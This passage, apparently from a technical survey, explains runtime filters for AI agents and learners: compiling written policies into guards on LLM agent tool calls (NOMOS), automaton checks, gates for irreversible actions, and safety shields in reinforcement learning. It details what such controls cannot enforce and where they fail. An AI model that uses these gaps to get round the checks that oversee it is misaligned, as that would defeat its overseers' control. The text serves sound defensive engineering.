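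Patterns in past behaviour are a questionable basis for a filter's rules, though. The algorithm guarantees that its model accepts every trace in the log, including those that break the rules. If staff once closed a ticket without resolving it, Precedence(R, C) does not hold throughout the log, so the algorithm does not derive it and the filter would permit closing unresolved tickets. If staff always sent a courtesy email after resolving a ticket, the model makes the email compulsory, and the filter would block actions that skip it, even though skipping it is harmless. Methods that accept patterns found in *most* cases tolerate occasional violations, but they are no better at telling a habit from an obligation.

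Discovery is more useful as an aid to experts. In the method Back and colleagues describe, modellers first write a few scenarios that the process should allow and a few that it should not. The discovery algorithm then suggests relations that fit the allowed scenarios, and the modellers decide which to keep.

### Compiling a written policy

Many organisations already have their rules in writing, and a language model can translate them into a form that a machine can check. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a policy document into a filter for the tool calls of language-model agents. A tool call is an agent's request to a piece of software, for example to cancel a booking.

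Each compiled rule lists the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks the tools while its condition holds, and a *precondition* rule blocks them until its condition holds. If a fact is missing, a precondition rule blocks the call and a forbidden rule allows it. The facts come only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the user has agreed.

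The compiler works in four passes:

1. It splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into statements of the form "block when …", choosing the condition from a fixed list. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority of the five to survive.
3. A conventional program checks every proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work.
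4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules and a report of every change.

Some of these rules closely match Declare templates. "Authenticate the user first" is a precedence rule. The confirmation rule resembles alternate precedence, because after each change to the database, the user must say "yes" again before the next one.

Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The third pass found these defects among the proposed rules:

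| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

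The first defect would have stopped every conversation at authentication. The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation, but the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a test on a separate set of proposals with all the checks switched off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so a better translator does not remove the need for checks.

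These checks establish that a rule can operate, but not that it means the same as the policy. One telecom policy included the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The rule written from it passed every structural check but banned payment requests *while a bill is overdue*, which is the only time they are legitimate.

Yu and colleagues therefore replay the compiled rules over recorded conversations of an agent that ran without a filter. They count how often each rule would have blocked a call in conversations that the benchmark scored as successful, and flag any rule that blocks at least 90% of the calls to a tool. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool for reactivating a phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls, so Yu and colleagues could drop the condition for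 payment requests and keep it for reactivation.

Replay misses subtler errors. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets these passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. The compiled rule refuses both kinds of change. Replay did not flag this error because the rules together would have refused only 31 of 43 calls to the tool concerned. The authors' hand-written rule set contained the same error, so comparing the two sets did not expose it either. They found it by having another language model review individual refusals and checking its objections against the transcripts.

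A compiler can also miss a clause, and in an open model that clause then goes unenforced. The language model proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

Even so, the compiled rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy, as judged by the hand-written rules, from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but task success did not fall significantly in either domain.

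### Checking the model before using it

The rules need to be checked as a set, wherever they come from. The most basic test is whether any trace satisfies all of them. One does if the product automaton has a reachable accepting state. If it has none, the filter will reject every complete suffix. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) also measures how severe the contradictions in a Declare model are, which helps modellers decide what to fix first.

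Partial contradictions are easier to miss. Suppose someone adds Absence(T) to the helpdesk rules because a team has been dissolved. The rules are still satisfiable, since traces such as ⟨R, C⟩ comply. But S now creates an obligation that cannot be met, so S is a *dead activity*, one that appears in no compliant trace. To find dead activities, a builder adds the formula F a to the rules for each activity a in turn and tests whether they remain satisfiable. For workflow nets, the soundness test checks for the same problem.

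This test has to include all the rules together. If Precedence(a, b) and Precedence(b, a) are both in force, neither activity can ever happen, because each has to wait for the other, although either rule alone is harmless. NOMOS checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, and Yu and colleagues report that its checks miss pairs of rules in which each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

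Some rules conflict only in certain cases, like those on paying and cancelling. If both rules are legitimate, De Giacomo and colleagues let the modeller add a rule about the two that states which should prevail. Without that rule, a filter has no compliant suffix to offer once the customer has cancelled.

The remaining errors concern meaning, and the best way to find them is to run the model on traces whose correct verdict is already known. A small set for the helpdesk could be:

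| Trace | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨S, T, R, C⟩ | accept | the normal case |
| ⟨R, C⟩ | accept | nobody assessed the seriousness, so nobody has to take charge |
| ⟨S, T, C⟩ | reject | nobody resolved the ticket |
| ⟨S, R, C⟩ | reject | nobody took charge |
| ⟨R, C, R⟩ | reject | work continues after closing |

The fourth trace shows that the DCR graph is wrong without the milestone, and the first would have revealed a rule that blocks its own precondition. Each rule needs at least one trace that triggers and satisfies it and one that breaks it. The trace ⟨R, C⟩ does not test Response(S, T), because a response rule holds trivially when its first activity, here S, never occurs.

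Past cases from the log are also useful if someone who knows the process reviews the ones the model rejects. Some will be real violations, and others will show that a rule is too strict. The reviewer should also check a sample of the accepted cases, because a missing rule never causes a rejection.

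## Checking a candidate: what to reject and when

Once the rules are expressed as an automaton, checking a candidate against them takes very little computation. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder, because a running case can have outstanding obligations without having broken any rule.

### The algorithm and its cost

Before deployment, the builder marks the failing states. A search that starts from the accepting states and follows the transitions backwards finds every state from which a compliant ending is possible. Any state that it does not reach is a failing state. At run time, the filter then works as follows:

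1. Replay the prefix from the start state, one transition per event, to find the current state q.
2. If q is a failing state, stop, because every candidate would fail.
3. Run the candidate from q, one transition per proposed event, and reject it as soon as it enters a failing state.
4. If the candidate is a complete suffix, pass it only if its last state is accepting. If it is a single action or an unfinished sequence, pass it as long as its last state is not failing.
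5. Go back to q and check the next candidate.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong in code. Candidates are hypothetical, so a filter that doesn't return to q checks the second candidate as if the first had already happened. Some automaton software also deletes failing states to save space, and a filter using such a trimmed automaton has to treat a missing transition as a rejection. De Giacomo and colleagues keep the failing states so that every event has a transition from every state.

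For a prefix of k events and n candidates of at most m events each, the check takes at most k + n·m table lookups. If the filter stores q between decisions, replaying the prefix takes only one lookup per new event. Checking 15 candidates of 30 events each then takes at most 450 lookups, which is negligible compared with running a neural network to generate them.

Turning the formula into an automaton, which happens before the check, is the computationally demanding step. With the method of De Giacomo and colleagues, it can take a number of steps exponential in the length of the formula. The resulting automaton may also be nondeterministic, meaning the same event can lead to several possible next states, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential growth. Their software therefore does the reachability analysis on the fly.

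The same loop can enforce rules about data values if the state includes counters. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can transfer money, with a daily cap on the total sent to each recipient. The checker keeps a running daily total for each recipient and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. With a cap of 1,000 and 700 already sent, it blocks a transfer of 400 but allows one of 250. The total must include only transfers that went ahead, or blocked attempts would count against the cap. For rules of this kind, the time per check grows only logarithmically with the number of stored totals.

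### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

A yes-or-no verdict is too coarse for a case that is still running. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts, based on the automaton's current state and the states it can still reach. In the helpdesk examples, S stands for assigning a seriousness level, T for taking charge, R for resolving the ticket and C for closing it.

| Verdict | State of the automaton | Example |
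|---|---|---|
| Satisfied for now | Accepting, but a non-accepting state is reachable | All three rules before the first event |
| Violated for now | Not accepting, but an accepting state is reachable | Response(S, T) after ⟨S⟩ |
| Satisfied for good | Accepting, and only accepting states are reachable | Precedence(R, C) after ⟨R⟩ |
| Violated for good | Not accepting, and no accepting state is reachable | The closing rule after ⟨R, C, R⟩ |

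The two "for now" verdicts become final when the case ends. A "for good" verdict cannot change, so the filter can stop monitoring a rule that has reached one, such as Precedence(R, C) after R. The three helpdesk rules taken together never reach "satisfied for good", because somebody could always work on a ticket after closing it.

Only "violated for good" justifies a final veto of a single action. "Violated for now" means that work is outstanding, which is normal in the middle of a case. If the filter also vetoed actions that lead to "violated for now", nobody could ever assess a ticket's seriousness. The filter would block S on every new ticket because S creates an obligation to take charge. A purchasing filter would block every invoice for the same reason.

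Vetoing only the actions that lead to a failing state blocks no more than necessary, because it blocks an action exactly when no compliant way of finishing the case includes it. A state that is not failing is either accepting, so the case may end there, or has a next action that leads to another state that is not failing. A system that starts in such a state and obeys the filter can therefore always end the case or take a permitted action.

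That argument assumes the system chooses every event. If a customer or another driver can push the automaton into a failing state, the filter also has to guard against their moves, as a shield does.

The same test shows which actions are currently forbidden. In the ticket-booking process of De Giacomo and colleagues, customers who pay and then cancel can no longer comply with the rules. Customers may also pay only once, and they must pay before they get a ticket. At the start, the only forbidden task is getting the ticket. After the payment, both paying again and cancelling are forbidden.

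When the prefix ends in a failing state, every action is forbidden and the check no longer distinguishes helpful actions from harmful ones. De Giacomo and colleagues handle this with *compensation* rules, which take effect once another rule is permanently violated. For example, if a customer has broken the rule against both cancelling and collecting a ticket, the compensation rule requires the customer to return the ticket. The formula has to require the return *after* the violation. Their simpler version only requires a return somewhere in the trace, so an earlier one would satisfy it. Once the original rule has failed, a filter can check candidates against the compensation rule and the remaining rules, and so prefer actions that compensate for the violation.

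### Whole sequences or next actions

Suppose a clerk has just assigned a seriousness level to a new ticket. The prefix is ⟨S⟩, somebody still has to take charge, and the predictor proposes three ways to finish:

| Candidate | What happens in the automaton | Complete suffix | First action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, C | T meets the obligation, R permits closing, and C ends in an accepting state | Passes | T passes |
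| R, C | R leaves T outstanding, and C then makes T impossible | Fails at C | R passes |
| C | C closes a ticket that nobody has resolved | Fails at once | C fails |

The two checks give different results for the candidate (R, C). The full sequence breaks the rules, but its first action is harmless because the case can still continue as ⟨S, R, T, C⟩. A suffix of R alone also fails, although its last state is only "violated for now", because the case would end there.

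The sequence check is always at least as strict as the check on the first action alone. If a complete suffix passes, its first action passes too, because the rest of the suffix is a compliant continuation. But the first action can pass even if the complete suffix fails.

The next-action check is the right test for whether to *permit* a step when the system commits to one step at a time. After the clerk resolves the ticket, the predictor will run again and may well propose T, so blocking R for a mistake in a later step that nobody has taken would be a false block.

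The sequence check is right when the whole sequence will run without another check, as when a script carries out a batch of updates overnight, or when the system ranks candidates by the cost or duration of the complete suffix, as Weinzierl and colleagues do. Say that T takes one hour, R takes two and C takes no time. The suffix (T, R, C) lasts three hours and (R, C) lasts two. A filter that checked only first actions would accept (R, C), because R is allowed as a first action, and the system would recommend R to save an hour. But somebody has to take charge (T) before the ticket can close (C), so the work takes three hours whether T or R comes first.

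The next-action check also cannot make a case progress. A predictor could propose S repeatedly, and each S would pass because T could still follow. The check guarantees only that compliance remains possible. If the software represents the end of a case as an action, the filter can block that action while T is outstanding, but if everybody forgets a ticket, there is no action to block.

A recommender that optimises complete suffixes therefore needs both checks. The sequence check removes plans whose costs depend on a forbidden shortcut, and the next-action check determines which individual steps are forbidden. In the example, the failure of (R, C) rules out that plan but does not justify forbidding R.

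### Looking a few steps ahead

Marking the failing states in advance requires a finite model small enough to search. A model of motorway traffic is usually too large, because it includes the positions and speeds of many vehicles. The checker can instead search forwards from the current situation for a limited number of steps, which is called bounded lookahead.

For a finite automaton with N states, looking ahead N − 1 steps is enough to determine exactly whether an accepting state can be reached, because the shortest route to one never visits the same state twice. The helpdesk needs only one step, since T settles the only obligation that can be outstanding. Twenty independent obligations can need 20 steps. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of that length, although a checker can avoid much of the work by merging sequences that lead to the same state.

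Practical checkers look much less far ahead. Könighofer and colleagues (2022) study problems where planning a short time ahead can avoid many violations. For each available action, their method computes the highest probability of avoiding a violation over the next k steps. Using the highest probability assumes that the agent will choose well later. Without that assumption, a checker with a long lookahead would reject nearly every action, because almost any driving action leads to a crash if the car then accelerates without ever braking.

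ABZ, a conference on formal modelling methods, set a motorway driving problem as its 2025 case study. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for reinforcement-learning agents that drive in a simulator. Its rule is that the time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, must never fall below two seconds. United Nations guidelines on collision warnings use the same value as the boundary for emergency action.

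In each cycle, the agent ranks its actions from best to worst. The filter updates a formal model with the current state of the agent's car and the surrounding vehicles. A model checker then takes the top action and searches for a run of the model that breaks the two-second rule. If it finds one, the filter moves on to the next action. The car receives the first action for which the search finds no violation.

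Tran and colleagues tested several agents on a single-lane and a three-lane motorway. They report that the filter effectively prevented collisions and improved compliance with the rule. Driving efficiency fell only slightly, judged by the distance travelled and by how often the filter approved speeding up and moving to the right-hand lane.

Limiting the depth of the search keeps each check fast, but it isn't enough to check that an action is safe until the next check, because the action may leave no safe action after it. Suppose the time to collision must be at least two seconds, and a car on a single-lane road is doing 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind another that keeps to a steady 15. The time to collision is 45/15 = 3 seconds. The car makes one decision per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. If it holds its speed for one second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres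 and the time to collision to exactly two seconds, so the action passes. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can for a second, the time to collision falls to 1.75 seconds, so every action at the second check is rejected.

At the next decision, even full braking fails the two-second threshold. After one second of braking, the gap is 17.5 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.75 seconds. Braking a second earlier would have raised it to 3.25 seconds, and a two-second search would have found the problem in time. The late braking would still avoid a crash in this case, with 7.5 metres to spare, because the threshold includes a margin. That margin may not be enough if the car in front also brakes.

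In Tran and colleagues' summary of their method, the filter goes down the list of actions until one passes. The summary includes no step for a cycle in which every action fails, even though the car must still receive an action.

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, took a different approach to the same problem. Their enforcer doesn't search a list of candidates. On a single-lane road, it replaces the agent's action with braking whenever the gap is no greater than a safe distance d, which comes from a published model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

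d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)).

Here v is the car's own speed, w the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time, a the car's maximum acceleration, b its braking rate and c the maximum braking rate of the car in front. The first three terms add up to the distance the car covers if it accelerates throughout the response time and then brakes to a stop. The last term is the stopping distance of the car in front. For the two cars above, with a response time of one second and 5 metres per second squared for a, b and c, the safe distance is 132.5 metres, while the two-second rule allows a gap of only 30 metres.

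The formula covers the whole manoeuvre until both cars have stopped, so the enforcer needs no search, but the car brakes earlier and more often. Even so, Bombarda and colleagues write that nothing guarantees a return to a safe state in every situation, since observations may be out of date and other vehicles may appear or change speed suddenly. Their enforcer is also inactive while the car is changing lanes.

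For straight-line driving, Prebet and colleagues (2025) modelled the cars' continuous motion in a logic designed for such motion. They proved that a controller avoids collisions for an unlimited time if it respects certain arithmetic constraints. A filter can check these constraints at each decision without reasoning far ahead, because the proof already covers future motion.

### What a filter can enforce when actions are irreversible

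A filter cannot enforce some rules no matter how far ahead it looks. Schneider's monitor, which can only halt a program, is limited to safety rules. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful enforcer called an *edit automaton*, which can hold an action and release it later. For example, it can enforce the non-safety rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. It keeps each payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives and then releases both, so a payment without a confirmation never goes out.

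This works only if the payment can wait. Ray examines agents whose tool calls take effect at once and cannot be undone. The filter in this setting, which Ray calls a *gate*, knows which actions have already taken effect and has correct answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. It must allow, block or replace each proposed action before seeing the next one. Ray sets two requirements:

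- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect comply with the rule.
- **Transparency:** if the proposed sequence complies, the gate lets every action through unchanged, at the moment the agent proposes it.

A gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything, and Ray's Theorem 1 establishes when it can be both. For any rule that at least one sequence satisfies, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety rule and an automaton of the gate's type can recognise the rule's *good prefixes*, which are the partial sequences that can still be extended to satisfy the rule. The automaton may have counters and stored data values as well as ordinary states.

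The next-action check is one half of the proof. The gate runs the automaton and blocks exactly the actions that would lead to a failing state. A safety rule can be broken only at a definite step, which the gate blocks. A compliant sequence contains no such step, so it passes unchanged.

The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety rules. If a rule is not a safety rule, some endless sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … breaks it even though every finite beginning of the sequence could still be continued compliantly. Suppose the agent proposes that sequence. The gate has to allow x₁, because some compliant sequence starts with x₁ and transparency requires the gate to allow compliant sequences. At each later step, the gate has the same information as it would have on some compliant sequence, so it has to allow the next action too. It therefore allows the whole sequence, which breaks the rule and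 contradicts soundness. Ray shows that random decisions do not help either.

The gate can serve as an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. It reads a finite sequence of actions and rejects the sequence at the first action it does not allow. The sequences it does not reject are exactly the good prefixes.

Proposition 1 uses the payment rule to show that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. Consider the compliant sequence ⟨pay, confirm⟩ and an endless sequence that starts with the same payment but never contains a confirmation. The gate must allow, block or replace the payment before it is clear whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment or replacing it with a different action alters the compliant sequence. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is gone and the gate cannot produce a confirmation. Replacing the payment with an equivalent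 one leaves the same problem.

The argument requires a stricter definition of soundness than the one in the paper. Ray counts a trace as unsafe only if some finite part of it cannot be extended to satisfy the rule. Under the payment rule, every finite trace can be extended this way, because a confirmation could always come next. A gate that allowed everything would then count as both sound and transparent, making the payment rule a counterexample to the theorem instead of an illustration of it. The proof works if soundness requires an infinite sequence of executed actions to satisfy the rule itself. For safety rules, the two definitions agree on infinite sequences, so the correction does not affect the rules that a gate can enforce.

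The helpdesk rule Response(S, T) has the same form as the payment rule. A filter can enforce the part about closing, which is a safety rule, but it cannot make anybody take charge.

A builder who needs more than this has to change the rule or the action. The simplest change is to require the confirmation before the payment, which turns the obligation into a precedence rule that a gate can enforce. If the confirmation can exist only afterwards, as with a receipt from the recipient's bank, the payment system may be able to hold the payment as a draft or in escrow. This restores the edit automaton's buffer but delays the payment. A third option is to combine the two steps into one transaction that either completes or has no effect, so the gate checks a single action.

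Ray also proves that letting a gate replace actions doesn't extend the range of rules it can enforce. Replacement can still make the gate more useful, because a safe substitute may serve the user better than a refusal. The theorem assumes that the gate's yes-or-no answers are correct. This is reasonable when the gate checks an approved list, but not when it relies on a fallible classifier to decide, for example, whether an email contains personal data.

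Ray's gate can always block safely, because in this model a blocked action has no outside effect and so cannot break a safety rule. Many physical systems lack this option. In the driving example, "do nothing" means continuing at 30 metres per second towards a slower car, so the filter has to check it like any other action.

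## Shields: computing in advance which actions keep safety possible

If the environment keeps changing even when an action is blocked, a filter needs a safe action to offer at every step, whatever has changed. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whether the valve is open or not. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

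Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and a learned controller proposes opening the valve. A check of the next second allows this, because the level cannot rise above 97. A check of a predicted sequence may also allow it. If the predicted flow is one litre in and one litre out per second, the predicted level stays at 95. But if two litres flow in and none flow out each second, the tank overflows in the third second, while the valve still has to stay open.

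Both checks establish only that some future follows the rules. The controller does not fully determine what happens, so the filter has to establish that the controller can follow the rules however much water flows in and out.

### The safety game

A shield does this by treating control as a *safety game* between the system, which picks the actions, and the environment, which picks everything else. The system wins if it never breaks a rule. The construction needs the rule automaton and a second automaton, the *environment abstraction*, which describes what can happen after each action. The abstraction needs no probabilities and may leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the heater's energy use. But it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do.

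1. Pair each state of the rule automaton with each state of the abstraction. The pairs are the states of the game.
2. Mark as dangerous every pair in which a rule has been broken.
3. Also mark every state from which, whatever the system does, the environment can force the game into a dangerous state. Repeat this until no new state qualifies.
4. The unmarked states form the *winning region* W.
5. In each state, allow exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game in W.

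The shield allows the actions {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where g is the state of the game, l is the latest observation and δ is the transition function. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

The search for failing states also works backwards, but it removes a state only if no continuation complies. The game also removes states where a compliant continuation exists but the environment can prevent it.

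The game for the water tank has 602 states. The level has to stay above 0 and below 100, and the worst cases near the limits are as follows:

| Action | Level after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open at 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | Blocked |
| Open at 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | Allowed |
| Close at 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Blocked |
| Close at 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Allowed |

The algorithm finds these limits by working backward from dangerous states. If the level is 98 litres and the valve must stay open for one more second, the state is dangerous because the environment can add two litres. A level of 96 with two more seconds to go is therefore dangerous too, so the shield must not let the valve open at 94. The controller can open the valve only at 93 litres or below and close it only at 4 or above. Within those limits, it is free to learn when heating is cheapest.

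Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as the abstraction permits. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation however well the learner behaved afterwards. If the real environment is not one of these, the block is false. For example, blocking the valve from opening at 94 litres is a false block if somebody is running a bath, because opening it would do no harm. A looser abstraction causes more false blocks.

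### Before or after the learner

A shield can be placed before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner provides a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner chooses one. Mathematically, this removes the unsafe actions from the learner's decision process. The learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, and several common algorithms have versions that do.

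A shield placed after the learner passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The learner needs no information about the shield, and the method works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained, so it suits a recommender bought from a supplier. In the simplest version, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance, which may have little to do with the learner's objective.

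### The ranked list, and why a safe action is always left

Alshiekh and colleagues improve on the arbitrary replacement by letting the learner rank one or more actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking. If all the ranked actions are unsafe, it picks a safe action outside the ranking. For example, a robot that can move in four directions might rank north, east and west. If each of these risks a collision, the shield sends it south.

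Such an action always exists as long as the game is in the winning region. For every observation, each state in the region has at least one action that keeps the game there, because the backward computation would otherwise have removed the state. If all the ranked actions leave the region, an action that stays in it must be outside the ranking, and the shield executes that action. The game is then still in the winning region at the next decision, so the same argument applies.

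The purchase-order technique can choose only among suffixes retrieved from the log, so it has no such reserve and resorts to its unchecked fallback. The shield's guarantee comes from the advance computation and from access to the full set of actions, and does not depend on the length of the ranking.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The game starts in the winning region. If it does not, no shield exists for these rules and this abstraction, and the builder has to relax one or the other.
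- The abstraction covers everything the environment can do. A burst pipe that drains three litres per second is not in the tank's abstraction.
- The shield's observations are correct and arrive in time.
- Every action passes through the shield, and the system can carry out whichever action the shield selects.
- The rules are safety rules.

If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as a win for the system. This is valid in the proof, which covers only environments that conform to the abstraction. But every action in the paradise state leads to a winning state, so a shield built exactly this way would allow every action from then on. An implementation should raise an alarm there instead.

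Late observations are a more ordinary problem. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) describes shields for sensor readings that arrive a fixed number of steps late. Such a shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached by now. A car's action, for example, must be safe wherever a pedestrian could have walked since the last reading. Computing the shield takes time exponential in the number of recent actions it stores.

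The same thesis improves how the shield chooses a replacement action. The shield can pick the action that leads furthest from any unsafe state, counted in steps, or the action whose resulting state would stay safe under the longest delay. In a grid-world test, both methods tended to stabilise the run, so the shield had to intervene less often afterwards.

### Rewarding an action that never happened

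If the shield replaces an action during training, the learner needs a reward for the action it originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two rules. The first assigns the rejected action a punishment, so the learner finds out that the action is unsafe without carrying it out. The second gives the rejected action the reward that the replacement earned. The learner may then keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Under either rule, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

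With a ranking, the learner can update its estimates for several actions at once. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it learns about four actions in one step, the three rejected ones and the replacement.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, written eight years later, recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) raises the related objection that learning can be spoiled if policy updates ignore the shield's rejections and treat the safe actions as the policy's own. The paper proposes a shield that the training algorithm can differentiate through, so that the updates account for the shield's influence. These concerns don't apply to a recommender that is no longer learning.

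Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Each shield for which they report a computation time took about two seconds or less to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when to surface and left the score unchanged. In the larger grid world, the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path, while the other learners found worse ones.

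These tests show how a shield performs when its model is accurate. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read the simulator's internal state, while the learner saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main downside is that it needs a model.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. In a gusty city, such a shield might ground a delivery drone permanently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds probabilities to the environment model and allows some risk.

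For each action a, they compute val(a), the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the system takes a and then always makes the safest choice. If v is the lowest such value among the available actions, the shield allows a whenever

δ · val(a) ≤ v.

The builder sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the shield never rejects every action.

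A relative threshold has the odd effect of being most permissive when the danger is greatest. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 2% if the safest action carries a 1% risk, and up to 80% if the safest action carries a 40% risk. If some action carries no risk at all, the shield blocks even a one-in-a-million risk.

An *absolute* threshold avoids this by setting the same limit everywhere. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one that allows an action if the system can afterwards keep the probability of harm within h steps at or below ε. In its drone demonstration, with a horizon of 20 steps, limits of 3% and 5% let the drone fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from them, while a limit of zero forced it to fly all the way round. Agents allowed a small risk also learned faster and collected more reward than those with no shield or a zero limit. However,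 an absolute threshold may leave some states with no allowed action.

Neither kind of threshold limits the risk of the whole run. Cano Córdoba proves this with a small example, illustrated here with invented numbers. A machine can run for another hour with a 5% risk of wrecking itself, or shut down for good with a 1% risk. The shield allows an action if the best chance of avoiding a wreck after taking it is at least 90% of the best chance available from any action. Shutting down now gives a chance of 0.99. Running for one more hour and then shutting down gives 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, which is above the required 0.89, so the shield allows the extra hour. The same choice recurs every hour, and the shield allows another hour each time. An agent that always chooses another hour is certain to wreck the machine eventually, although every decision passed the check.

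At every step, the shield wrongly evaluates actions as if the agent will behave safely from the next step on, and it does not count the risks already taken.

Keeping such an account helps, but it cannot restore everything a classical shield offers. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the overall probability of harm and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the system to room 1 or room 2, each room offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit is 50%. A policy that chooses disaster only in room 1 meets the limit, and so does one that chooses it only in room 2. A shield that leaves both policies alone has to permit disaster in both rooms, because its decision depends only on the room the system is in, not on what the policy would have done in the other. A third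 policy can then choose disaster in both rooms and come to harm every time.

Builders therefore have to give something up. Heck and colleagues' *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about unseen branches. It is safe, but in their tests it permitted no more than a classical shield. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the best and allows only the safest actions once the accumulated risk exceeds the limit. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A third construction starts from a safe shield and uses recorded runs to add permissions one at a time, as long as the overall limit holds. The resulting shields were safe and much more permissive, but the method can need a great many recorded runs. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead makes the risk allowance part of the state, so that every policy that bases its choices on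 this enlarged state is provably safe.

### Learning the model as well

Jansen and colleagues estimated how the opponents in *Pac-Man* move by counting their moves in small arenas, so the accuracy of the shield's probabilities depends on those counts. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a set of plausible probabilities and builds a shield that is safe for all of them. If the sets come from enough samples, the shield is safe in the real environment with high confidence.

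Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model. While the agent trains, their method arranges the agent's action sequences and their outcomes into a tree. It then merges branches that appear to behave alike to produce an automaton, from which it builds a shield in the usual way. Merging lets the shield block an action the agent has never tried if a similar one ended badly.

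Two changes keep the shield from restricting the agent too much early on. It treats actions with unknown outcomes as safe, and it merges branches only if they agree over a sufficiently long sequence. Both make sense for exploration, but the first reverses the caution of an ordinary shield. The safety proof applies only once the learned automaton covers the real system's behaviour, and until then the agent discovers dangers by encountering them.

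In all seven test environments, dynamic shielding produced fewer training episodes with violations than training without a shield. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77%. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controller was safe in 73% of test runs, compared with 80% without the shield. Dynamic shielding is useful in a simulator, where violations do little harm, but thousands of violations would be unacceptable on a physical machine.

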